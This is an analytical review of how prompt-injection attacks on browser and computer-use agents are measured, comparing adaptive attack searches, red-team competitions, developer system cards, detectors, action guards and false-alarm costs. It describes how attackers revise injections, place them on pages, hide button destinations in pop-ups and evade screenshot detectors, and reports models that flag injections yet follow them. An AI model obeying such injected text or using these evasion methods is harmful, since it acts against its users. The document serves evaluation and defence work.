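Each task runs in a sandbox that holds the page, the agent's tools and invented private data. The tester defines success before the first attempt, and a verifier checks the agent's final answer, the state of the sandbox or both. The first attempt uses the original injection. If it fails, the verifier identifies which parts of the attacker's goal are still unmet, and a critic model analyzes the log to find out why the attempt failed. A generator model then writes a new version, and the sandbox resets. The generator may change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not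 the user's task or the rest of the page.

A search that always edits its latest attempt can get stuck on one idea. BrowseSafe-Adapt therefore groups past attempts by strategy and by the part of the goal they failed to meet. It favors groups that have come close to the goal, gives some extra weight to those it has rarely tried, and occasionally returns to the original injection and the best versions so far.

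| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | After revision, up to 64 attempts | Goals that change application state | Goals that change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
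| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

The first column is a very poor predictor of the second. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for second place against the original injections, with six successes each in 1,024 tasks, but Kimi came last against the revised ones. The original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 about four times as often as against GPT-5.5, but the revised ones succeeded less than half as often. A buyer who chose an agent by its resistance to the original injections could easily have picked one of the least resistant to revised attacks. For the same reason, a score of zero against reproduced attacks, such as the one in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, does not show what a persistent attacker could do.

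The last two columns separate attacks of quite different severity. An attack on the answer changes what the agent tells its user, for example by adding a false claim or an unwanted link to a summary. An attack on application state makes the agent change something, such as a file or a message. The published percentages are consistent with 700 attacks on the answer, 291 on application state and 33 in neither column, probably because they required both. The overall rates therefore mostly reflect attacks on the answer. If the two kinds had equal weight, GPT-5.5's rate would be 55% instead of 65%, Sonnet 5's would be 24% instead of 31%, and Kimi K2's would barely change.

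The better models also stand out in the difference between the two kinds of attack. Attacks on state succeeded against Sonnet 5 in about 23 of 291 tasks and against Kimi K2 in about 266. A false sentence in a summary can still do harm if the user acts on it, but the user has a chance to notice it first.

The attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 in about 314 tasks, and most of these were among the 284 in which Chen and colleagues found that it succeeded against all seven agents. Some combinations of page and goal seem hard for any current model to defend against, although several may just have goals that are easy to satisfy.

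### What the 64 attempts add

The success rate rises from a few per cent to over 90% both because BrowseSafe-Adapt changes the injection and because it allows 63 more tries. If the first attempt's success rate had applied independently to all 64, the attacks would have succeeded in 73% of tasks against Sonnet 5 and 31% against Kimi K2. The measured rates were 31% for Sonnet and 95% for Kimi. Revising the injection evidently produced much better wordings against Kimi. Against Sonnet, repeated attempts kept failing on most tasks, so the calculation far overstates the effect of trying again. Replaying the original injection 64 times without changes would separate the two causes properly.

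The figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite include an intermediate point.

| Attempts | Measured success | Independent attempts at 4.00% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 4.0% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 28% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 93% |

The agreement at 64 is a coincidence. Most of the gain came within the first seven revisions, and the next 56 attempts added only 15 percentage points. A benchmark limited to eight attempts would have found most of this agent's weaknesses with much less computation, but that might not be true of a stronger model. The success rate after each attempt is therefore worth publishing along with the final rate.

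Flash-Lite's search used an average of 9.73 attempts per task, counting 64 for each task where no attack succeeded. That is roughly 10,000 agent runs for 958 successes, so the same experiment gives a success rate of about 10% per attempt and 94% per task.

The number of attempts measures only part of this attacker's effort. After every failure, the attacker also runs a critic, Claude Opus 4.7, and a generator, which was Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V3.1. Chen and colleagues also mention an initial memory and a "transfer bank" for the Flash-Lite search. If these contained lessons or injections from earlier searches, some of the effort came before the first counted attempt.

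The attacker here also sees a lot, whereas someone who posts on a forum can't read the logs of a stranger's agent. But they could open an account with the same product, practise on their own agent until an injection worked, and post only that version. The 64 attempts are a reasonable model of that practice. They don't estimate how often the final injection would work on other users, whose tasks and settings differ. To measure that, a tester would run each successful injection, unchanged, on user tasks that weren't used in the search.

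### MUZZLE and the choice of where to attack

BrowseSafe-Adapt starts from an existing hostile page, whereas MUZZLE has to find where on a website an injection would reach the agent. Syros and colleagues first let the agent carry out the user's task on a clean site and record which parts of each page it reads. A model ranks those parts by how visible they are to the agent, how much text they hold and what privileges an attacker would need to write there. The search then puts a harmless placeholder in the top-ranked part and checks how it appears in the agent's input.

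After that, MUZZLE tests possible wordings on the model alone, using one saved request, and runs the whole agent only when a wording looks promising. This saves time but makes "number of queries" ambiguous, because a query could be a single model call or an agent run of many steps. A single call takes far less compute, so a tester should count the two separately.

When a run fails, a judge model tries to identify the cause. If the agent received the injection but ignored it, the search changes the wording. If the injection never reached the agent or was truncated, the search tries another place on the page. Exposure and compliance also determine an ordinary attack rate, and an attacker who can tell which one failed wastes fewer attempts.

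While searching for an attack, MUZZLE's attacker runs their own copy of the agent and reads all traffic between it and its model. To carry out the attack, they need only an ordinary user's ability to post, though some attacks also use a website they own.

Syros and colleagues tested this on a closed network of websites called The Zoo. Unlike the separate sites in WebArena, these can exchange information, so a comment on one site can send the agent to do damage on another. The main results are for GPT-4o in Browser Use, an open-source scaffold. The team ran each attacker goal five times.

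| Site | Attacker goals | Runs | Agent adopted the goal | Agent completed the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 3 | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Forum | 3 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Classified advertisements | 3 | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| From one site to another | 2 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 11 | 55 | 43 | 18 |

The attack succeeded in 18 of 55 runs (33%), and at least once for 10 of the 11 goals (91%). The exception required the agent to fill in a long form to set up a connection that leaks project activity. GPT-4o adopted this goal in most runs but never completed it, so the length of the form stopped the attack. Either percentage is fair to lead with if its denominator is given. Each run in this table is a whole search with many revisions, so the 33% is a rate per search, not per injection.

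The study's headline result is a count of 44 attacks, which includes results for other models and a second scaffold. People verified each attack by hand, so false successes are less of a concern than in most automated searches. But the count has no denominator, and it rises the longer the search runs. The attacks also cover only ten attacker goals. They are good evidence that such attacks exist on these sites, but weak evidence of how vulnerable one agent is compared with another.

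Syros and colleagues also measure how long MUZZLE takes to find a working attack and how much of that time each stage of the search takes. More studies should do this, because anyone could find an attack that takes an automated search ten minutes, but one that takes a week may only be worth finding for a valuable target.

### People against models

In the January 2025 evaluation, CAISI also tested how much new attacks would change the result. The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. The model would have seemed fairly robust if tested only on the standard attacks, against which it had improved on its predecessor.

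The red teamers developed their attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, and CAISI measured the 81% success rate on held-out tasks. This makes the figure more convincing, because an attack whose wording exploited a quirk of one task would have failed on the others. The attacks also worked without further tuning in the other three settings, which simulate travel booking, banking and Slack, so a real attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

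This result and BrowseSafe-Adapt's 95% measure different things. CAISI's attackers prepared a text and used it on unfamiliar tasks. Chen and colleagues' attacker customised the text for each task, and any success along the way counted. The second procedure should give higher attack success rates against the same agent, even if the attackers are equally skilled.

The security company Gray Swan later invited many more people to a public competition to attack 13 frontier models acting as tool-using, coding and computer-use agents. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each model.

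That last fact is less informative than it seems. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded against a model, there would have been an 85% chance of at least one success. The differences between the models are more informative, and CAISI found them to be sharp, with no consistent link to capability. The competition's rates are successful attempts divided by all attempts, so they also depend on who took part. Thousands of weak attacks from beginners would lower every model's rate without making any model safer.

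Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. A tester with a small budget can therefore develop attacks on the most robust model available and then try them on the rest. Testing a robust model with injections developed on a weaker one would make it look more robust than it is.

### Developers' own figures

AI developers describe tests like these in system cards, the capability and safety documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's are unusually detailed about injections. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported on the card for Claude Opus 4.6 and presented Anthropic as the only developer that published numbers for injection risk. The card separates results by type of agent, number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on.

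| Model and setting | Attacker and attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Chrome extension | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | Model only | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Chrome extension | The same | Improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 attempt | None | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | None | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | On | 57.1% |
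| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | None | 0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 attempts | – | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic, whose internal attacker tries and combines injection techniques already known to work. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

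Attempts against Opus 4.6 also weren't independent. At 17.8% per attempt, eight independent attempts would have given a success rate above the 78.6% that the attacker reached with up to 200, so some scenarios must have been very resistant. Still, a reader who saw only the single-attempt rate would have missed most of the risk from a persistent attacker, and one who saw only the coding result would have missed all of it.

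Ranking the rows against one another would be misleading because the tests differed. Opus 4.6 and its predecessor were tested through different interfaces, one graphical and the other a browser extension, and against attackers with different budgets, so the gap between 78.6% and 8.0% doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is ten times as vulnerable. A percentage after 100 attempts could also be a share of attempts or a share of environments, which can differ as much as Flash-Lite's 10% and 94%. A developer's internal attacker also changes over time. It may gain new techniques between two cards, which would make a newer model look worse, or the developer may train the newer model against the old attacker, which would make it look better than it would against an unfamiliar one.

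Comparisons within a single test are safer. After 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, two other Anthropic models. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 fits Anthropic's statement in the July 2026 Opus 5 card that the model's largest agent safety gains were in resisting injections, across coding, computer use and browser use. The differences among Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are too small to mean much without the number of scenarios.

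The 0% for Opus 5 in the browser is remarkable, and The Decoder contrasts it with OpenAI's admission a few months earlier that injection might never be fully solved. But it applies to Anthropic's own scenarios and software. A developer who chooses the model, the safeguards and the attacker has more ways than an outsider to arrive at a low number, even with the best intentions. In June 2026, Anthropic included a live bug bounty in a system card, in which outsiders look for working attacks. This helps because the developer doesn't control what they try.

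These figures are already a few models old. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the model's system card again has a section on injections (listed in Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

For OpenAI and Google, the independent tests are a better basis for comparison than system cards. BrowseSafe-Adapt tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 with the same tasks, verifiers and limit of 64 attempts. Its results of 65%, 93% and 31%, respectively, can be compared directly, at least for those three models and that attacker.

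## Testing defences and counting false alarms

Testing a separate defence added to an agent takes more than measuring the attack success rate, because a defence that blocked every page would reduce that rate to zero. The tester also needs harmless pages on which the defence should do nothing, the same agent without the defence as a baseline, and an attacker who tries to get past both the agent and the defence.

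### What each kind of defence can see

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's prompt to ignore injected instructions. Some versions add examples of an agent refusing them. A detector is a separate program that checks each page for injected instructions and raises an alarm before the agent acts. An action guard checks each action the agent proposes against the user's request.

| Defence | What it can notice in a tree | What it can notice in a screenshot |
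|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Any injected text that reaches the agent | Any injected text that the agent can make out |
| Detector | Exact wording, including hidden labels; link addresses only if the tree keeps them | Visible wording and odd layouts, but not where a button leads |
| Action guard | A click on an element unrelated to the task | The same, if the guard can tell what is at the clicked point |

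*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads only screenshots. It flags unusually smooth images and uses text recognition to look for phrases such as requests for passwords. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained detector that reads the user's task, the screenshot and the page's HTML, which is reduced to text and tag names. That reduction presumably removes link addresses, which HTML stores inside the tags.

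*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, an action guard that reads the task, the current screenshot, a summary of earlier steps and the proposed action. When DeAction rejects an action, it outputs the reason, and the agent proposes a different one.

### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

None of these three defences can detect where a button leads, and AdaptiveVPI exploits this. Zhang and colleagues wrote six pop-ups that look like ordinary notices: two human-verification checks, two sign-in prompts and two permission requests. The button leads to a fake login form, a hostile permission page or a harmful download, but its destination is only in the HTML. Combining six pop-ups, three destinations and ten websites gives 180 pages for each type of agent, or 360 in total. Each page is run three times, so each defence is tested in 540 runs per type of agent.

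In the adaptive version, the attacker is a language model with information about how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but no access to its weights. It can test up to ten versions of each page, including the original, and receives the defence's response after each test. It may reword the pop-up and adjust the background, but not change the destination or the user's task. Zhang and colleagues then run the selected page three more times and count only those runs, so a chance success during the search doesn't inflate the score.

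The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful act, the strictest of the benchmark's three measures.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed pages | Browser agent, revised pages | Computer-use agent, fixed pages | Computer-use agent, revised pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
| WASP's warning | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
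| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Simple image classifier | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Across all the defences tested, including several not in the table, harmful completion on the fixed pages averaged about 81% for browser agents and 78% for computer-use agents, so most of the defences had failed before the attacker revised anything. Adaptive attacks raised the averages to 92.0% and 91.9%.

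Adaptive attacks weakened SnapGuard the most. Its early success came almost entirely from the smoothness check, because the browser screenshots had plain borders that made the whole image look smooth. An attacker who receives the measured smoothness after each attempt can look for a version of the page that passes. Adaptive attacks also made DeAction and the worked examples much less effective on computer-use agents.

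The missing entries in the first row make the table harder to interpret. Most rates under adaptive attack are higher than the undefended rates, perhaps only because the revised pop-ups are more persuasive, so they don't show that the defences made the agents less safe. The image classifier is a rough substitute for the missing control because it raised no alarms on the fixed pages. The browser agent's rate with the classifier was 95.6%, so by comparison SnapGuard still prevented about 15 percentage points of harm, and DeAction about 21.

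### One small model and replayed runs

The main agent in these tests was Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The same model also revised the attacks and replaced the larger model that Ning and colleagues had used in DeAction. A stronger agent might ignore more of the pop-ups, and a stronger guard might judge clicks better. Attack pages that succeeded against Qwen also succeeded against two other models, with average success rates of 84% to 95%, but those models have only 12 and 30 billion parameters. The results therefore provide little evidence about frontier models.

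For the fixed pages, Zhang and colleagues tested each detector or guard by replaying the undefended runs and cutting each one off at the first alarm, instead of running the agent again. This is reasonable for a detector that only stops the agent, and it removes chance differences between detectors. It is less suitable for DeAction, which is supposed to send the agent back to try again. A corrected agent might finish the user's task or propose a second harmful action that the guard lets through. Alarms also ended the runs in the adaptive test, so neither test covers DeAction's correction step.

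Ning and colleagues did test that step, on high-risk cases from RedTeamCUA.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | OSWorld tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

These results are much better than AdaptiveVPI's, but the attacker didn't know about the guard. The actions in RedTeamCUA's injections, such as deleting a system folder, are also easier to recognise as unrelated to the task than clicking "Continue".

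### Why WARD scores 100% elsewhere

In its developers' tests, WARD flagged every attack in collections drawn from the pop-up study, EIA, VPI-Bench and WASP, and reduced the attack success rate on VPI-Bench to zero. In AdaptiveVPI, however, it prevented almost no attacks.

Both results can be right, because the attacks differ in how openly they state the malicious task. Zhang and colleagues tested three defences, WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction, on their browser agent using VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the task openly. Each defence reduced the rate of harmful completions from 35.1% to zero. A request to sign in again contains no such instruction, and an honest site might use the same words.

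Cao and colleagues had also tested WARD against an adaptive attacker, which got past it on only 3% to 6% of samples with ten attempts. But they had trained WARD against the same attack procedure on different websites. A validator also discarded any candidate it didn't classify as a valid malicious injection, which may well have excluded harmless-looking pop-ups like those in AdaptiveVPI. The difficulty of an adaptive test depends on which attacks its rules allow, as well as on the number of attempts.

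### Attacks without an instruction to find

WAInjectBench shows the same weakness across a wider range of attacks. Liu and colleagues tested 12 detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless texts, and on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. The best single text detector, which prompts GPT-4o to judge whether a text contains a malicious instruction, caught 27.7% of the malicious texts. It caught 92% of the EIA form fields that contained an explicit instruction and none of those without one.

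The image detectors had a similar gap. When any one of them could raise the alarm, together they caught every WASP screenshot but only 12.8% of those with WebInject's small pixel changes. They also flagged 16.8% of harmless screenshots. Requiring a majority to agree removed the false alarms but reduced overall detection from 49.8% to 1.2%.

Training a detector on one attack often didn't help against others. A text classifier that Liu and colleagues trained on WASP's injections caught 90% of the WASP samples it hadn't seen and none of the other attacks. An image classifier trained on EIA's screenshots also caught more of the attacks from WASP and VPI-Bench, but it raised more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues rewrote WASP's injections by hand to remove explicit instructions, the GPT-4o detector's catch rate fell from 70% to 36%. Each sample in this benchmark is a single text or image,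 so the results don't show how many of the missed attacks would have succeeded against an agent.

### The price of stopping everything

Zhang and colleagues also tried to repair WARD by training it further on AdaptiveVPI's attack pages.

| | Original WARD | Retrained WARD |
|---|---|---|
| Harm completed, browser agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| Harm completed, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| Harmless pop-ups flagged, browser agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |
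| Harmless pop-ups flagged, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |

The harmless pop-ups used the same page designs as the attacks, but with a legitimate notice and no harmful destination. The retrained detector seems to have learned largely to flag pop-ups in general. It also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench, while the original detector flagged none. The 0% figure is for fixed attack pages of the kind it was trained on, so an attacker who revised the pages might still get through.

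When a hostile pop-up looks like a legitimate one, a detector has little basis for telling them apart unless it can check where the button leads. Giving it the link address would probably help more than training it on more screenshots, although an attacker can also choose an address that looks legitimate.

### Five per cent over forty pages

A false alarm rate of 5% per page sounds tolerable. If alarms on different pages are independent, the chance of at least one during a task that visits 40 harmless pages is

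1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

There would be two false alarms per task on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm during a task at 5%, the false-alarm rate per page would have to be about 0.13%, or one page in 780.

False alarms aren't independent. A detector triggered by one shop's page design may flag every page of that shop and none elsewhere. This spoils fewer tasks than the same number of scattered alarms would, but it makes the shop unusable. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured both rates for detectors that check what software tools return to an agent in AgentDojo.

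| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |

The first two detectors flag almost the same share of outputs, but PIGuard would stop fewer tasks, perhaps because its alarms are concentrated in fewer of them. ProtectAI v2 flags only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a low false alarm rate on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

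The false alarm rate also depends on the unit counted, such as a comment or a whole page. Liu and colleagues found that their combined text detector flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages in that collection have 6.7 of them on average, so about 15.5% of harmless pages would trigger an alarm, again assuming independence. An agent visiting 40 such pages would almost certainly be interrupted at least once.

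Setting a threshold doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate either. Du and colleagues set SnapGuard's smoothness check to flag 5% of harmless images, but the complete detector, which also searches for suspicious phrases, flagged 14% of harmless screenshots.

### Frontier models as detectors

Large general-purpose models raise many false alarms when asked to detect injections. The table covers the HTML pages in BrowseSafe++. The share of attacks flagged is calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates, and the last column assumes that alarms are independent.

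| Detector | Attacks flagged | Clean pages flagged | Chance of a false alarm in 40 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 99% | 25.3% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 98% | 21.0% | over 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.3% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 81% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.4% | 42% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, has an advantage here because Chen and colleagues trained it on other pages from the same collection. Its false alarm rate rises to 5.8% on the accessibility tree. Claude Fable 5.1 isn't in the table because its result depends on how one counts refusals. It declined to classify more than a quarter of the pages. Its false alarm rate on HTML is 6.5% if refusals are excluded and 23.6% if they count as alarms.

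Half of the pages in this test contain an attack, whereas almost none do in ordinary browsing. If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, GPT-6 Astra would raise about one correct alarm and 143 false ones for every 1,000 pages. Users who saw that many warnings would soon stop reading them. The real false-alarm rate could be lower, because the clean pages are copies of pages where someone had planted an injection and may look more suspicious than average.

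### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

Models sometimes follow injections that they can recognise. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models, and Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra.

Over all 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged in the other test. This doesn't show that recognition failed to protect the agents, because the models flagged nearly 80% of attacked pages on average. Sonnet 5 flagged about 98% in this format, so it had flagged almost any injection it followed. Its 19.74% is therefore close to the total share of pages on which it followed an injection.

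The judge counted a model as having followed an injection if it made any movement towards the injected instruction, including using a tone or format that only the injection had asked for. The task prompt also told the models to complete every step without asking for confirmation. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, replayed injections fully achieved the attacker's goal against Sonnet 5 in only about 2% of tasks, so most of the 19.74% was probably partial or harmless compliance.

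A model that detects injections well isn't necessarily a safe agent. A developer could have the model classify each page before acting on it and block any page it flags. For Sonnet 5, this would stop nearly all of these injections but also block at least a fifth of the clean pages.

### What an alarm costs the user

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the defence does next and on how good the agent is. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites an AgentDojo result in which a detector's false alarms reduced GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

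Chen and colleagues added BrowseSafe-Guard to an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and replaced each flagged page with a notice. The detector flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent's success on clean tasks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. That is about 71 false alarms and 68 fewer completed tasks out of 1,024, so nearly every false alarm seems to have made the agent fail a task.

WARD's false alarms appear to do less harm. With a GPT-4o agent on WebArena, the smaller version wrongly flagged about 20 of 7,605 steps, and the agent lost three of 802 tasks. But GPT-4o fails most WebArena tasks, and a false alarm adds to the loss only when the agent would otherwise have completed the task. The same detector could cause a more capable agent to lose more tasks.

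False alarms do less harm when an action guard gives the agent feedback instead of ending the run. In its developers' live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps across attacked and clean runs, and the agent corrected 78% of the flagged actions, which is probably why success on OSWorld barely changed. In AdaptiveVPI, where an alarm ended the run, DeAction interrupted 43 of 60 harmless browser runs and 5 of 60 harmless computer-use runs. None of the detectors tested there interrupted any harmless runs. DeAction also let through 70.4% of the fixed attacks on the browser agent, so with that small model as its guard, it was poor at identifying which clicks to stop.

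Feedback takes time, though. DeAction's checks took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step, which adds nearly five minutes to a 40-step task. An action guard can't start until the agent has chosen an action, but a detector needs only the page, so it can run while the agent is still choosing. WARD took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds per page and the agents took 3.6 to 12 seconds per step, so the agent rarely has to wait.

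### What to report together

A fair test of a defence runs the same tasks with and without the defence, and in each case with and without an attack. The attacker should have the same number of attempts against the undefended agent as against the defended one, which would fill the gap in AdaptiveVPI's first row. The developers' own tests of four defences differ in which of the necessary measures they cover.

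| | DeAction | WARD | SnapGuard | BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, without and with the defence | 32% → 2% (OpenCUA-72B) | 77% → 0% (browser agent on VPI-Bench) | No agent; flagged 66% of attacks | 93.6% → 84.2% (64 attempts) |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 39.0% → 39.6% | 3 of 802 lost | Not measured | 97.9% → 91.2% |
| False alarms | Not separated from correct alarms in live runs | 0.2% to 0.35% of steps | 14% of screenshots | 6.9% of pages |
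| Time per check | 7.2 seconds | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds, alongside the agent | 1.8 seconds | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds |
| Attacker's knowledge of the defence | None | Sees the detector's reasoning, in a test without an agent | None | Revises after watching the defended agent |

BrowseSafe-Guard has the least impressive reduction in harm, but the attacker had 64 attempts against the agent and the detector together. After eight attempts, the attack had succeeded in 60.4% of tasks with the detector and 78.9% without it. The detector raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0 but did not prevent the attack.

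## How far a low attack rate generalises

Some models have attack success rates close to zero on injection tests without any separate defence. Such a result does not by itself show that a model resists injections in general, that it would do so in any software, or that a product built on it is safe. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Nicholas Saban, June 2026) is a good case for testing these inferences because it reports an attack success rate of zero and gives enough detail to examine what produced it.

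### Zero successes in 140 runs

Saban built eight small websites, including a staff portal, a shop and a bank, and wrote injections for them by hand. Ten of the injection templates imitate published attacks, based on the descriptions in the papers. The agents received a screenshot and an accessibility tree and had 10 to 15 steps per run.

Of the study's 793 runs, 564 are single-step reading tasks with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded in about 6.5% of those, nearly always by telling the agent that its task was already complete, which shows that the scorer can register a success. Another 71 runs are longer tasks with the same models. Only 158 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Saban leaves out 18 of these, which gives the headline result of 0 successes in 140 multi-step runs.

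The 18 excluded runs come from a bank task whose answer key gave the balance as $12,450, while the page showed $8,432.67. In two of these runs, one for each model, the agent stopped without reporting a balance, as a hostile banner had told it to. Saban calls the exclusion conservative, but it lowers the attack rate, and the faulty answer key doesn't affect whether an agent obeyed the banner. Including the bank task gives 2 successful attacks in 158 runs (1.3%).

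### Where 2.60% comes from

Saban puts a 95% upper bound of 2.60% on the true success rate. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The standard 95% interval for such counts, the Clopper–Pearson interval, puts its upper limit at the value of p where this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁴⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/140) ≈ 2.60%

The 140 runs pool two models, so someone who uses only one of them needs a separate upper bound on its attack rate. If the runs were split evenly, each model would have 70 and the bound would be 1 − 0.025^(1/70), or about 5.1%, but the actual split is less even. The totals for each stage of the study also imply that four of the 140 runs contained no attack.

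| Runs counted | Successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, as published | 0 of 140 | 2.60% |
| Both models, attacked runs only | 0 of 136 | 2.7% |
| One model, if the split were even | 0 of 70 | 5.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6, attacked runs only | 0 of 80 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4, attacked runs only | 0 of 56 | 6.4% |
| Both models, with the bank task | 2 of 158 | 4.5% |

All of these bounds are too low if the runs aren't independent. Saban ran each of the ten imitations four times, on two tasks with two models. An agent that ignores a fake compliance notice on a time-off form will probably ignore it in an email too, so the extra run adds less information than a new attack would. Statisticians often correct for this with an effective sample size:

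effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs that share a template, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 140 runs are equivalent to 56 independent ones, and the bound rises to 6.4%. If the four runs always agree (ρ = 1), the 140 runs are equivalent to 35, and the bound is 10%. ρ can't be estimated from Saban's data because every run had the same outcome. Tasks also repeat, since the imitations and the comparison of attack categories use only three of the benchmark's 24 multi-step tasks once the bank task is excluded.

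Some of the zero attack rates also come from agents that couldn't complete the user's task. GPT-5.4 did not finish the task in any of its ten email runs with the imitations, which Saban attributes to the step limit. The agent completed the task in 28 of the 40 imitation runs, and the upper bound on the attack rate for 0 of 28 is 12%. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 20 attacks in the same test but completed the user's task only once.

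### The average attack and the best one

Even an independent sample would bound only the average success rate over the kinds of attack that Saban sampled. Suppose one of the benchmark's 56 templates always worked and the other 55 never did. The average success rate would be 1.8%, below 2.60%, and 140 randomly chosen attacks would all miss the working template about 8% of the time. An attacker who knew which template worked would succeed in every run. For any single template with four runs, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 60%.

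Saban also tried to find a better attack automatically, with a simplified version of AutoInject. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes the full system, which trains a small language model to write injections. Saban lacked the budget for that and used a simpler search that adds a string of random tokens to a hand-written injection, then changes half of the tokens in the best string so far. The search had five attempts for each of ten combinations of task and template on each model. None of these 100 runs, which cost about $10 in total, succeeded.

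The search's only feedback was a 1 if the agent obeyed and a 0 if it didn't, so a string of zeros didn't show whether any attempt had come close. In effect, it made five random guesses per combination. BrowseSafe-Adapt, by comparison, had up to 64 attempts and a model that analysed each failure. Saban describes the result as a ceiling in one passage and a floor in another, and adds that a trained attacker might well succeed. The 100 runs do show that appending a few random strings isn't enough to break these models.

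### Other pages and other files

Saban then ran the same two models on the public test pages of VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues' benchmark of visual injections. These 50 runs used the same software and nearly the same scoring rule as the main experiment. The agents attempted the attacker's goal in 1 of 30 runs on the shop, travel and news pages, where the injection is in a pop-up, and in 5 of 20 runs on the email and messenger pages, where it is part of the content.

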